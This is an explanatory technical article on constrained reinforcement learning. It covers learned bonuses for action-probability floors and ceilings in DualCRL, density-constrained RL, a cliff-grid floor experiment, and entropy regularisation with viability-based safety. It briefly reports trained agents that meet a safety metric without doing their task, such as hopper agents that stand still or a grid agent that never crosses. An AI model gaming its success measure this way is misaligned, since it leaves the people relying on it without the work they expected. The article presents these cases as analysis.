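The correct bonus minimises the last column, which is why the programme over values is a minimisation. Any other bonus overstates the fork's value. In training, the bonus starts at zero and takes time to grow, so at first the agent will make choices before the fork as if the floor did not lower the fork's value.

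The bonus doesn't depend on the floor. It is the difference in value between the two routes, so it is still 4 with a floor of 0.3. But the offset falls to 1.2, and both adjusted values become −6.2, which is again the value of the mixture, 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−9).

Several bounds in one state work the same way. At the delivery robot's junction, the inspection bay has a floor of 0.1 and the fast road has a ceiling of 0.6. The bay gets a bonus of 6 and the fast road gets a penalty of 4. The offset is −0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.8, which is a gain this time because the ceiling's term is larger than the floor's.

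| Exit | Value | Bonus or penalty | Offset | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 | −4 | +1.8 | 7.8 |
| Back road | 6 | 0 | +1.8 | 7.8 |
| Inspection bay | 0 | +6 | +1.8 | 7.8 |

All three exits end up at 7.8, the value of the junction under the bounds. The 6 and the 4 are also the rates at which expected reward rises as each bound is loosened slightly. A designer who trains an agent with DualCRL could therefore use the learned bonuses to see which bounds would raise expected reward most if loosened.

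The offset can be read as a score. Suppose the robot gains 0.7 points each time it takes the detour at the fork and loses 0.3 points each time it goes direct. Its expected score is at least zero exactly when it takes the detour at least 30% of the time. This score acts as a second reward, and constrained reinforcement learning usually handles a minimum on a second reward's expected total by adding that reward to the first with a learned weight. With a weight of 4, the detour gains 2.8 and the direct route loses 1.2, so both are worth −6.2.

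De Cooman and Suykens present action density bounds as a new type of constraint. Mathematically, each bound is a constraint of an older type with a particular second reward. Their formulation adds a way for the designer to state the bound directly, without having to construct that reward.

### Why equal values are not enough

Once the two routes have the same adjusted value, the robot can no longer use that value to decide how often to take each. At the fork with a floor of 0.3, always going direct, always taking the detour, and every mixture of the two have an adjusted value of −6.2. The best bounded policy is among those with the highest adjusted value, but most of the others either violate the floor or take the detour more often than necessary.

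A learner that keeps only a table of action values, as Q-learning does, needs a rule for breaking such ties. The version of DualCRL without a separate policy splits the probability evenly among the tied actions. With two routes and a floor of 0.5, the even split happens to be correct. With a floor of 0.3, it satisfies the bound but takes the detour too often, so the fork is worth −7 instead of −6.2. With a floor of 0.7, it violates the bound. At the delivery junction, it would give each exit a third of the probability, and the junction's true value would be about 5.3 instead of 7.8.

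In practice the values are estimates and almost never tie exactly. The learner therefore always takes whichever route has the slightly higher estimate, and it may switch after the next update. De Cooman and Suykens recommend an actor-critic method unless the designer knows beforehand that a deterministic policy is enough. In an actor-critic method, one model (the actor) stores the action probabilities and a separate model (the critic) estimates the values.

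Tied values give the actor no guidance either, but its probabilities carry over from one update to the next and change gradually. When the detour's probability is below 0.3, the bonus grows and the actor raises that probability. When it is above 0.3, the bonus shrinks and the actor lowers it. The floor affects the actor only through these changes in the bonus.

Entropy regularisation breaks the tie. With a temperature α, the best policy at the fork takes the detour exactly 30% of the time when the direct route's adjusted value is α log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85α, higher than the detour's. At a temperature of 1, this requires a bonus of 3.15 rather than 4, because the entropy term already makes the robot take the detour occasionally. The probabilities could then be calculated from the values, but at low temperatures the result is very sensitive to errors in the values. At a temperature of 0.01,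 an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two values would change the detour's probability from 30% to either 14% or 54%.

### The training loop

DualCRL stores the state, action, reward and next state of each past step in a replay buffer. At each training step it draws a small batch from the buffer and updates up to four models.

The critic learns the adjusted action values. Its target is the sum of the recorded reward, the current modification, and γ times the critic's average estimate for the next state, weighted by the actor's action probabilities there. The actor shifts probability towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The density model estimates d(s). It can count visits on a small grid, and for larger problems De Cooman and Suykens suggest standard methods for estimating a distribution from samples.

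The fourth model holds the bonuses and penalties, and it learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_L(s,a)\left(1-\frac{d(s)L(a|s)}{p(s,a)}\right) + r_U(s,a)\left(\frac{d(s)U(a|s)}{p(s,a)}-1\right)\right]$$

over the steps in the batch. If the robot takes the detour 10% of the time and the floor is 30%, the first bracket is 1 − 3 = −2, and minimising the expression pushes the bonus up. If the robot takes it 60% of the time, the bracket is 0.5 and the bonus falls, though never below zero.

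Since p(s,a) equals d(s)π(a|s), the density d(s) cancels and the fraction in the first bracket equals L(a|s)/π(a|s). A learner that can compute π(a|s) could therefore enforce bounds on action probabilities without the density model, though it would still need the model for bounds on visits.

Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for how seldom rare actions appear in the buffer, but it also makes the updates erratic. With a floor of 0.3 on an action the agent takes once in a thousand visits, almost every visit leaves the bonus unchanged, and then a single sample raises it by 299 times the learning rate. If the agent stops taking the action, the bonus stops growing, so some exploration is necessary, and entropy regularisation provides it.

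De Cooman and Suykens chose the learning rates by trial and error for their two test problems, the cliff grid and a swinging pendulum.

| Model | Learning rate, cliff grid | Learning rate, pendulum | Training steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Actor | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| Density model | 0.004 | none | 1 |
| Bonuses and penalties | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 10 |

The density model should learn faster than the actor, or it will describe how the agent used to behave. If the bonuses change too slowly, the agent violates the bounds for a long time, but if they change too fast, they overshoot before the critic has adjusted to them.

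Some overshooting would occur even with a perfect critic. At the fork, the actor moves towards the detour at a speed proportional to the bonus minus 4, and the bonus rises at a speed proportional to 0.3 minus the detour's probability. A weight on a spring follows the same equations. The bonus climbs to 4 while the robot still always goes direct. It is well above 4 by the time the detour's probability reaches 0.3, so the probability keeps rising. Without damping, the probability swings between 0 and 0.6 indefinitely. Its average is 0.3, but it could be anywhere in that range when training stops.

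Entropy regularisation damps the oscillations in proportion to the temperature, so lowering the temperature during training weakens the damping. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes the same problem for constrained reinforcement learning in general. Policies trained with multipliers oscillate, which leads to constraint violations and makes the results sensitive to settings such as learning rates.

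### Earlier methods that bound visits

The idea of learning multipliers for a density came from work on how often an agent visits a state. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, showed that the density of states and the value function are dual, both for decision problems with discrete states and for physical systems that move continuously. Their density is the amount of something in a state, such as the number of vehicles on a stretch of road, so it doesn't have to sum to 1.

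One example in the paper is a city area divided into seven regions. Congestion reduces traffic flow when a region holds more than a critical number of vehicles, so each region should stay below that number. At each step, a vehicle chooses which neighbouring region to enter next. Vehicles with different destinations have separate policies but share one limit on the central region. The multiplier for that limit acts as a penalty on every vehicle there, and it rises until enough vehicles go around the region, like a congestion toll.

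Chen and Ames also used a ceiling of zero to keep a system out of danger. Their system was a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a pole on one side. Under the Segway's existing controller, the pole would have hit an obstacle. Their method found the safe controller closest to the existing one after 223 rounds of adjusting the multipliers. In a test on the real machine, the Segway accelerated before reaching the obstacle, which tilted the tip of the pole down far enough to clear it.

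Their algorithm for decision problems with discrete states needs the transition probabilities. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) removed this requirement in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent trains with any standard method on the reward r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s), where σ₋ is a bonus for states with too few visits and σ₊ is a penalty for states with too many. It then estimates the state density from new experience, raises each multiplier σ₋ and σ₊ in proportion to any violation of its bound or lowers it in proportion to any slack, and trains again.

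They tested this on simulated electric vehicles in Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to keep enough energy without crowding the stations. Over ten trials, their method kept the density at the stations below the limits and earned the highest reward, while three existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning exceeded the limits at some stations. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the other three can't take a separate limit for each state directly and had to use thresholds converted from those limits.

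The main difference from an action-density bound is that the visit bonus has no offset. The offset keeps a floor on an action from making the state more attractive, whereas a floor on visits is meant to attract the agent to the state. The visit bonus therefore makes the state look better than it is, and the designer has to subtract its effect to get the true average reward. For example, if the agent spends the required 20% of its time in a state where the bonus is 3, its adjusted average reward is 0.6 too high.

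Some visit bounds are impossible to meet, such as the 70% floor on the corner of the textbook grid. The bonus there would keep increasing by the same amount every round, even though the agent already went straight to the corner. The programme over visits then has no solution, and the optimum of the programme over values goes to minus infinity. A bonus that keeps growing is therefore a warning that the bound may be impossible to meet.

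De Cooman and Suykens saw a mild version of this problem in their pendulum test. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it while staying out of the upper right quadrant and avoiding high speeds. The trained agents swung up on the left and avoided the highest speeds, but the visit plots still showed some time in the forbidden quadrant. Some of this time was unavoidable because some episodes started with the pendulum already there.

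### Where the guarantees stop

In a state the agent never visits, d(s) is zero and the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, which every policy satisfies. The linear programme then leaves the action probabilities in that state undefined. De Cooman and Suykens avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. If training doesn't meet this assumption, a robot could satisfy all its lower bounds along its usual route but violate them when someone puts it down in a different corridor. Starting some training episodes in the bounded states would help. A forced move avoids the problem because it applies in any state the agent reaches.

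Violations during training are unavoidable with this approach, because the bonus grows only while the agent falls short of the floor. The same is true of visit bounds. In the conclusion of *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee stated in their abstract doesn't cover training, and they report occasional violations in early rounds. If a single violation could cause harm, the designer should build the bound into the policy, as some poker algorithms do with minimum probabilities.

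Building the bounds in is probably better in most cases when a designer needs only floors and ceilings, since it is simpler and always exact. Learned rewards are more useful when a designer wants to combine action bounds with constraints that involve the whole environment, such as visit quotas or a limit on total energy use. De Cooman and Suykens handle all of these the same way, by adding the reward modifications together. They also allow constraints on transitions, which can discourage abrupt changes from one step to the next.

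The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions with exact values, so they don't account for the errors a neural network adds. To keep the bonuses from going negative, De Cooman and Suykens suggest passing the network's output through the function log(1 + eˣ), which is always above zero. Bounds that aren't binding therefore always keep a small bonus or penalty when they should have none. A network also generalises between similar states, so a bonus meant for one state can affect the rewards in others like it.

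Qin and colleagues have a partial result on errors of this kind for visit bounds. If each round of training finds a policy within ε of the best one for the current multipliers, the multipliers end up within a constant times √ε of their correct values. Halving this error bound requires training to be four times as accurate. The proof requires the objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least a certain amount everywhere. Average reward is linear in the visit shares, so the result applies only after the designer adds a regularisation term. The proof also assumes that the density of the trained policy is known, but in practice the learner has to estimate it.

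De Cooman and Suykens leave the analysis of approximation errors in DualCRL to future work. Their pendulum agents used neural networks, but with bounds on visits and speed rather than on action probabilities. The paper tests bounds on action probabilities only on the cliff grid, where a table stores a separate number for every state and action.

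## A 50% floor on stepping towards the cliff

De Cooman and Suykens ran two experiments with DualCRL on the cliff grid. In the first, the agent could spend almost no time in two unstable squares near the edge, and sideways moves along two ridges had an extra cost, so it learned to go around both the squares and the ridges. The constraint in the second experiment instead pushed the agent towards danger, by setting a floor on its probability of stepping towards the cliff.

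### The teacher, the floor and three snapshots

The second experiment has a teacher policy that keeps as far from the cliff as possible. On this grid, that means climbing to the top row, following it to the last column and coming down to the goal, which takes 17 moves instead of the 13 along the edge. Training pulls the agent towards the teacher by adding the following term to the reward at each step:

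$$-\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_T(a|s)}$$

Here π_T(a|s) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. The term's average over the agent's choices in a state is zero if the agent copies the teacher exactly and negative otherwise. If the teacher gives every action the same probability, the term amounts to ordinary entropy regularisation.

The floor requires the agent to step down with a probability above 0.5 in every square of the top row except the first and last. An agent that obeys this will rarely follow the teacher's route, because its probability of crossing all ten squares without stepping down is at most 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The corners don't need a floor because the agent climbs through the first column and has to go down in the last column anyway.

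The temperature decays exponentially from 1 to 0.01 over 50,000 training steps. The intermediate temperatures in the table are calculated by assuming a constant decay rate.

| Training step | Temperature | What the agent has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | about 0.69 | Copies the teacher in every square |
| 8,000 | about 0.48 | Moves away from the top row and explores more of the grid |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | Takes a shorter path that runs closer to the cliff |

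At step 4,000 the agent still violates the floor, because copying the teacher in the top row means going right. The bonus for stepping down starts at zero and is updated once every ten training steps, so by then it has had fewer than 400 updates to grow.

The bound moved the agent off an over-cautious route and closer to the cliff. This helped because the agent always moves in the direction it chooses on this grid, so the teacher's longer route only wastes time. But constraining a policy does not necessarily make it safer. The same method that kept the agent off the unstable squares in the first experiment moved it towards the cliff in the second.

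### How large the bonus has to be

In the top row, the teacher pulls the agent to the right and the bonus pulls it down. The size of the bonus that meets the floor follows from a result in the paper. De Cooman and Suykens prove that with a teacher and a temperature α, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_T(a|s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Take a state with two actions, where the better one is worth Δ more than the worse one. Write T_B and T_W for the teacher's probabilities of the better and the worse action, and put a floor L on the worse one. DualCRL adds a bonus x to the worse action, and the offset cancels out of the comparison. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

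$$\frac{\pi(\text{worse})}{\pi(\text{better})} = \frac{T_W}{T_B}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{x-\Delta}{\alpha}\right)$$

The agent meets the floor exactly when this ratio equals L/(1 − L). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

$$x = \Delta + \alpha \ln\frac{L}{1-L} + \alpha \ln\frac{T_B}{T_W}$$

If the result is negative, the agent already takes the worse action more often than the floor requires, and the right bonus is zero.

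The first term is the difference in value, which is the whole bonus when there is no entropy term. The other two depend on the temperature and cancel out when L equals T_W. The regularisation therefore reduces the bonus needed when the floor is lower than the teacher's probability for the action, and increases it when the floor is higher. With a uniform teacher that probability is 0.5, so the robot at the fork, with a floor of 0.3 and a temperature of 1, needed a bonus of only 3.15 to make up a difference of 4.

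The next table gives the bonus for two actions whose values differ by 1.

| Teacher's probability of the worse action | Floor | Bonus at α = 1 | Bonus at α = 0.1 | Bonus at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.60 | 1.46 | 1.05 |

In the last row, most of the bonus at high temperature offsets the teacher's bias against the action. If the teacher never took the action, T_W would be zero and no bonus would be large enough to meet the floor. A designer who combines a floor with a teacher therefore has to give the teacher a nonzero probability of taking the floored action.

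On the cliff grid, Δ is zero in the top row if only the ordinary reward is counted. The goal is to the right and below, so a shortest route can start by going either right or down, and the agent needs a bonus only because of the teacher. The paper doesn't state the teacher's exact probabilities. If the teacher goes right with probability 0.97 and takes each other direction with probability 0.01, the last term of the formula is about 3.2 at step 4,000, 2.2 at step 8,000 and 0.05 at the end. The full bonus required is roughly twice as large, because an agent that has stepped down also departs from the teacher on its later moves, but that part shrinks with the temperature too.

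During training, the bonus grows from zero while the bonus needed to enforce the floor shrinks. The floor starts to hold when the two are equal. In De Cooman and Suykens's description of the same process, the agent gains freedom to depart from the teacher as the temperature falls, and the updated bonuses make the bounds more important.

The formula also shows that, with a teacher, a learned bonus no longer reflects only how much the floor reduces reward, but also the teacher's resistance. This floor doesn't reduce reward at all, yet the bonus in the top row is 3, which a designer might mistake for a large loss of reward. The bonuses are a better guide to lost reward once the temperature is low.

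### Whether the floor made the difference

It is less clear how much of the change in route is due to the floor. At a temperature of 0.01, the teacher has little influence and the shortest path is best with or without the floor, so an agent trained without the floor should end up on the same path if training works. To isolate the floor's effect, we would need a run with the same teacher and temperatures but no floor.

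The paper's text reports no cliff-grid run without the floor. In the pendulum test, however, De Cooman and Suykens compare the constrained agents with a baseline trained without the constraints, using ten trained models. The code for both tests is public. Its README, reproduced on the *dualcrl* page of Ecosyste.ms, an open-source software index, describes constrained set-ups for both environments but mentions no cliff run without the floor. A job file sets the constraints, so the comparison should be easy to add.

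Until then, a calculation gives some idea of the answer. Suppose the teacher takes its preferred direction with probability 0.7 and each of the others with 0.1. On the edge path, the agent departs from the teacher on 11 of its 13 moves, because the teacher would go up. Each of these moves has a penalty of α ln(1/0.1), or 2.3α, compared with 0.36α for a move the teacher prefers. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the edge path's total penalty is about 19α larger than the top row's, and its reward is about 3.5 points higher. Without the floor, the top row is the better route until the temperature falls below about 0.18, at around step 18,000. With the sharper teacher from before (0.97 and 0.01), the edge path becomes better at a temperature of about 0.07, around step 28,000.

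With the floor, half of the agent's choices in the top row take it down, and it has to climb back up each time. Following the teacher's route therefore takes three moves per column on average, compared with one along a lower row. For both of these teachers, the benefit of the shorter route outweighs the teacher's influence at every temperature in the schedule, so the best policy with the floor never follows the top row, even at the start of training.

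In the experiment, the agent was leaving the top row by about step 8,000. This is later than the best policy with the floor would leave, as expected since the bonus takes time to grow, but much earlier than the best policy without the floor would. So the floor probably made the agent leave earlier, though the falling temperature would have brought it to the same final path anyway. The calculation depends on the teacher, because one with only a mild preference for the top row would hold the agent there for a much shorter time, and the floor would explain less.

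Consistent with this reading, De Cooman and Suykens argue that even a bound that isn't binding on the best policy is useful in practice, because it can guide the agent towards good regions while it learns. Here the floor conflicts with the teacher rather than with the task. This is an easy case for a floor because the forced action is as good as any other in every square where the floor applies.

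### The same floor in other places

A floor of 0.5 can also keep the agent away from the cliff. Suppose the designer removes the teacher and the floor in the top row, and instead requires the agent to step up with probability at least 0.5 in each of the ten squares along the edge. The chance of walking the whole edge is again at most 1 in 1,024. On average the agent gets through about two squares before it steps up to the middle row, where it can carry on to the goal.

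This floor adds at most two moves to a crossing, since a crossing that leaves the edge takes 15 moves instead of 13. It also soon takes the agent off the edge, where a stray move could make it fall. At the textbook's rate of stray moves, this reduces the share of crossings that end in a fall from about 22% to about 5%.

If the second and third rows become part of the cliff, except in the first and last columns, the teacher's route is the only safe one. The original floor on stepping down in the top row then makes the agent step off that route with probability at least 0.5 in each of ten squares. Each attempt succeeds with probability at most 1 in 1,024, so the agent can expect at least 1,023 falls before its first safe crossing.

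The agent can't improve on this by learning. More training would give it better estimates of how bad a fall is, but every policy that satisfies the floor has the same minimum chance of falling in each square. If the floor is L and applies in n squares, the expected number of falls before a safe crossing is at least

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^n} - 1$$

| Floor on stepping down | Chance of a safe crossing | Expected falls before one |
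|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,023 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.11 |

The agent's one way to avoid falling is to stay in the first column. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 point per move forever is worth −100. A single fall loses about that much, so with a floor of 0.5 the best policy never tries to cross. This upstream effect means the agent gives up on its task. With a floor of 0.05, trying to cross is worth about −78, so the agent should still try. The best policy changes at a floor between 0.06 and 0.07.

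An agent that stays in the first column also satisfies the floor automatically, so checking only whether it meets its constraints would not reveal that it never reaches the goal.

On the altered grid, DualCRL would also have to learn a strange bonus of about 195 points for walking off the cliff. In the last of the ten squares, going right and then down to the goal is worth about −4. Stepping down makes the agent fall and return to the start, which is worth about −199 in total if the agent then stays in the first column. The bonus would have to make up this difference for the agent to step down half the time. While the bonus was still growing, the agent would violate the floor but fall less often. If the policy had a forced move built in instead, the falls would start immediately.

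These cases differ in the loss from one forced step, which Shani and colleagues use to bound the overall loss from forced moves. The loss from one step is zero for stepping down on the original grid, two moves for stepping up from the edge, and more than 100 points for stepping down after the collapse. The third case has the same floor in the same squares as the first, so a designer can't judge a floor from its size and location alone. The designer also has to check the loss again whenever the environment changes.

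A similar condition applies to limits on the size of an action. De Cooman and colleagues say their limits can provide strong safety "when correctly applied".

### Smaller, temporary and conditional floors

The simplest remedy is a smaller floor. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the expected number of falls from 1,023 to 0.67. But on the original grid, a floor of 0.05 would do little to get the agent off the teacher's route, which was the floor's purpose. An agent following the top row would slip down about once in every two crossings, adding two moves each time, so the whole route would take about one extra move, compared with about 20 under a floor of 0.5.

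No floor works on both grids, because one large enough to change the agent's route on the safe grid is too large to be tolerable on the dangerous one. A smaller floor makes most sense when the designer needs only an occasional action, such as an inspection, and doesn't mind which route the agent takes.

The designer could also lower the floor along with the temperature, since the agent in the cliff experiment needs the floor only while the teacher is strong. If the floor were always half the temperature, it would start at 0.5 and end at 0.005. On the collapsed grid, the final floor would cause about 0.05 falls per safe crossing. The agent would lose nothing on the original grid, where the shortest path is the best one at low temperatures. Lowering the floor over time works for floors meant to help the agent explore, but not for a floor on something the agent should keep doing. It also gives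 no protection if the grid collapses early in training.

In DualCRL, the learned bonus doesn't disappear when the designer removes the floor. The method lowers the bonus for an action only when that action appears in the training data, so it can keep an old bonus for a long time in a square the agent rarely visits. But the offset is proportional to the floor, so it disappears immediately, and without it the old bonus can attract the agent to the square. It would be safer to set the bonus to zero at the same time as the floor.

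The third remedy is to make the floor depend on what the agent observes. If the agent can see whether the square below is solid, that information is part of its state, and the designer can write

$$L(\text{down}|s) = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the square below is solid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This floor has its full effect on the original grid and none on the collapsed one. The designer could also add a ceiling of zero on stepping into any square known to be deadly. Then, if someone forgot to remove the 50% floor for such a step, the floor would exceed the ceiling, and the feasibility check would detect the conflict before the agent moved.

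Of the three remedies, this one addresses the cause of the problem most directly, but it relies on the agent's sensors. If the agent mistakes a deadly square for a solid one on 10% of its visits, independently each time, the floor makes it step down with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, in each square. It then averages 0.67 falls per safe crossing, the same as with a constant floor of 0.05. If the agent instead always misreads one particular square and gets the other nine right, it falls there half the time and averages one fall per safe crossing.

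The designer also has to anticipate a hazard to include it in the condition. A floor that depends on whether the ground is solid doesn't help if the new danger is a vehicle crossing the second row. A more cautious rule would apply the floor only when the agent has positive evidence that the step is safe. The agent would then sometimes miss a forced action it could have taken safely, which on this grid adds a few moves.

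Another approach is to attach constraints to a manoeuvre instead of a place. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, do this for motorway driving. An option is a skill that lasts for several time steps, and they define separate options for manoeuvres along the road and across it, each with built-in safety and comfort constraints. With a floor on such a manoeuvre, the agent would still have to choose it a certain share of the time, but the manoeuvre's constraints would limit what happened next. On the cliff grid, the equivalent would be a floor on "move down if the square below is solid, otherwise stay in the row".

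## Entropy and forbidden actions beside a fenced cliff

Capping the probability of every deadly step at zero, as suggested for the collapsed grid, leaves fewer permitted actions in the squares next to the danger. This does not affect an agent that only collects reward, since it would avoid those steps anyway. But an agent trained with entropy regularisation also earns a bonus for varying its actions, and it can earn less of that bonus in squares with fewer permitted actions. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that such an agent keeps away from the danger, and that the temperature controls how far away it stays.

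### Viable actions and δ-safe policies

Massiani and colleagues define safety by whether failure can still be avoided, since a car heading for a wall too fast to brake is certain to crash even though it has not crashed yet. A state is viable if some policy avoids failure from there forever. An action taken in a viable state is viable if it leads to another viable state, and critical if it makes failure unavoidable. For example, accelerating at the last moment when braking would still have worked is a critical action.

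A safe policy never takes a critical action, while a δ-safe policy takes each one with probability at most δ in every viable state. The bound applies to each action separately, so in a state with three critical actions their total probability can be as high as 3δ.

The ceilings need to apply to critical actions, not just to the final step into failure. If the designer banned only the final step, the car could reach a state where every action leads to the wall. All the ceilings there would be zero, so no policy could satisfy them.

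### How a fence limits entropy

The test grid has five rows and five columns. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the whole right-hand column is the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.95. In the fenced version the agent can't step into the cliff, so it has three actions instead of four in the squares beside the cliff. Walking into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is but still counts as an action, so only the fence reduces its choices.

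A safe policy's entropy in a state is at most ln k, where k is the number of viable actions, and it reaches this maximum when all k are equally likely. The maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside the fence and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 elsewhere. Since the agent earns α times the entropy at each step, the most it can earn from entropy is about 0.29α lower on each visit to a square beside the fence.

The actual loss depends on how often the agent would have taken the forbidden step. With entropy included, the value of a state is α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α). If the agent would have taken the step with probability q, that step contributes a fraction q of the sum, and removing it lowers the state's value by

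$$-\alpha \ln(1-q)$$

Suppose the forbidden step is worth 1 point less than each of the other three. At a temperature of 1, the agent would take it 11% of the time without the fence, and the fence lowers the square's value by 0.12. At a temperature of 8, those figures rise to 23% and 2.06. Passing the cliff one row higher takes about one extra move, so the agent should stay close to the fence at a temperature of 1 and move away from it at 8.

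Massiani and colleagues solved the grid at temperatures of 1, 4 and 8, and found that at higher temperatures the most likely route is further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal. The agent keeps its distance even though it can't fall, whereas Sarsa takes the safer path on the textbook cliff because a random move could send it over the edge.

They also solved the grid for an agent rewarded only for entropy. If it starts on the left, its most likely route leads to the top left corner, even though all four actions are available forever in the goal column. To reach the goal, it would have to pass squares near the cliff, and with this discount factor the early loss of entropy outweighs the later gain.

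The agent makes moves towards the fence less likely, and this effect weakens with distance from the fence. It doesn't rule those moves out, because that would reduce its choices in the next row up and lower its entropy there too.

Massiani and colleagues measure a policy's robustness by its discounted cumulative entropy, and prove that this never falls, from any viable state, as the temperature rises. They considered counting the viable actions in the states the policy visits instead, but that can mislead because a room with many exits would score well even if all but one led somewhere with few choices left. A policy gets entropy from those exits only if it sometimes uses them, and doing so limits the entropy it can gain afterwards.

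### Replacing the fence with a penalty

To build the fence, the designer has to know which actions are viable. Designers who don't know this usually subtract a penalty p from the reward when the agent fails, and hope p is large enough.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without entropy regularisation, any penalty above some finite value makes every optimal policy safe and also optimal for the original constrained task. On the five-by-five grid without a fence, the agent needs five moves to get from the start to the goal, for a discounted return of −4.5. Stepping off the cliff immediately gives −1 − p, where p is the penalty, because the agent then stays in the cliff and receives zero reward from then on. With no penalty, stepping off would therefore be the best plan, but any penalty above about 3.5 makes walking to the goal better.

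With entropy regularisation, no finite penalty is exact, because probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α) are never zero. If falling is worth D less than each of three equally good safe actions, the agent falls with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{D/\alpha}}$$

Reducing this probability to 1% requires a D of 3.5α, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3α. The probability would be zero only if the gap D were infinite.

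The theorem in *Viability of Future Actions* is therefore about approximation. For any temperature α and any positive δ and ε, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy is δ-safe and gives every viable action a probability within ε of what it would be behind the fence. The proof first finds a lower limit v₁ on the value of viable actions, which holds for every penalty. It then shows that the value of a critical action is at most u₁ + αu₂ − pu₃, where the first two terms limit the reward and entropy the agent can still collect, and u₃ is the smallest discounted amount of failure that a critical action can cause. Each critical action has a probability below δ once

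$$p > \frac{u_1 - v_1 + \alpha\,(u_2 - \ln \delta)}{u_3}$$

As the penalty grows further, the critical actions' terms in the sum Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) shrink to zero. The Bellman equation then approaches that of the fenced grid, so the probabilities of the viable actions approach those in the fenced grid.

For the small grid, at a temperature of 1 and with δ = 0.01, this formula gives a penalty of about 121, far more than necessary, because the proof assumes that a fallen agent collects more entropy than is possible and that a safe one collects none. The formula is more useful for showing how the threshold depends on α. Massiani and colleagues point out that a high enough temperature eventually overcomes any fixed penalty, so a designer who raises the temperature to keep the agent further from the cliff also has to raise the penalty.

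Discounting can weaken the penalty. If failure comes 20 steps after the critical action, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the penalty to 36% of its full size at the moment of choice, so it has to be 2.8 times as large to have the same effect. The necessary penalty grows exponentially with this delay, but a designer who can recognise states where failure is inevitable can avoid the problem by applying the penalty earlier. Ending the episode at failure also helps, because the agent then loses all the entropy bonus it could have collected afterwards. On the grid, the lost bonus is up to 27.7α, so this extra penalty rises automatically with the temperature.

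A designer can also remove the remaining risk after training by having the agent always take the policy's most likely action (its mode). This is never a forbidden action once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

### Tests with noisy actions

Massiani and colleagues then tested whether agents that keep their distance cope better with disturbances to their actions. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy method with an entropy bonus, on two simulated machines. For each temperature, they trained 25 agents without noise, then ran the mode of each agent's policy for 100 episodes, adding a random disturbance of up to ±ε to every action.

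One machine was a pendulum that started upright. The reward was highest at a lean of 40 degrees, but the motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there, and leaning past 90 degrees counted as failure. The other was the hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying upright. The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure.

| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1 |
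|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 28% | 96% | 67% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum's motor accepts commands between −2 and 2, so at ε = 2 the noise can be as large as the strongest command. Raising the temperature helps a lot on both machines, but the benefit levels off. On the hopper, the results vary a lot between training runs, and at a temperature of 1 the agents failed in 11% of episodes even without noise.

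The extra robustness also reduced the reward. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from the target angle. The hopper moved more slowly, and some of the high-temperature agents learned to stand still. Since only falls count as failures, an agent that stands still has a high success rate without doing its task.

Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters. In De Cooman and Suykens's cliff experiment, the low final temperature was harmless only because the agent always moved as it intended.

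The evidence that policies with more entropy tolerate more noise comes from these experiments. The proofs, which assume finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions, show that a higher temperature gives more entropy and that penalties can approximate a fence. They do not show that more entropy helps a policy withstand noise. Massiani and colleagues suspect that entropy makes the agent behave as if the constraints were somewhat tighter than they are, but leave the proof to future work.

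An exact guarantee against action noise may not exist. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that entropy regularisation can't solve any robust problem in which an adversary changes the transition probabilities. Action noise is a disturbance of this kind because it changes where each chosen action leads. The result rules out an exact match between the entropy-regularised and robust problems, but it doesn't rule out improvements like those in the table.

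### When the narrow way is the right one

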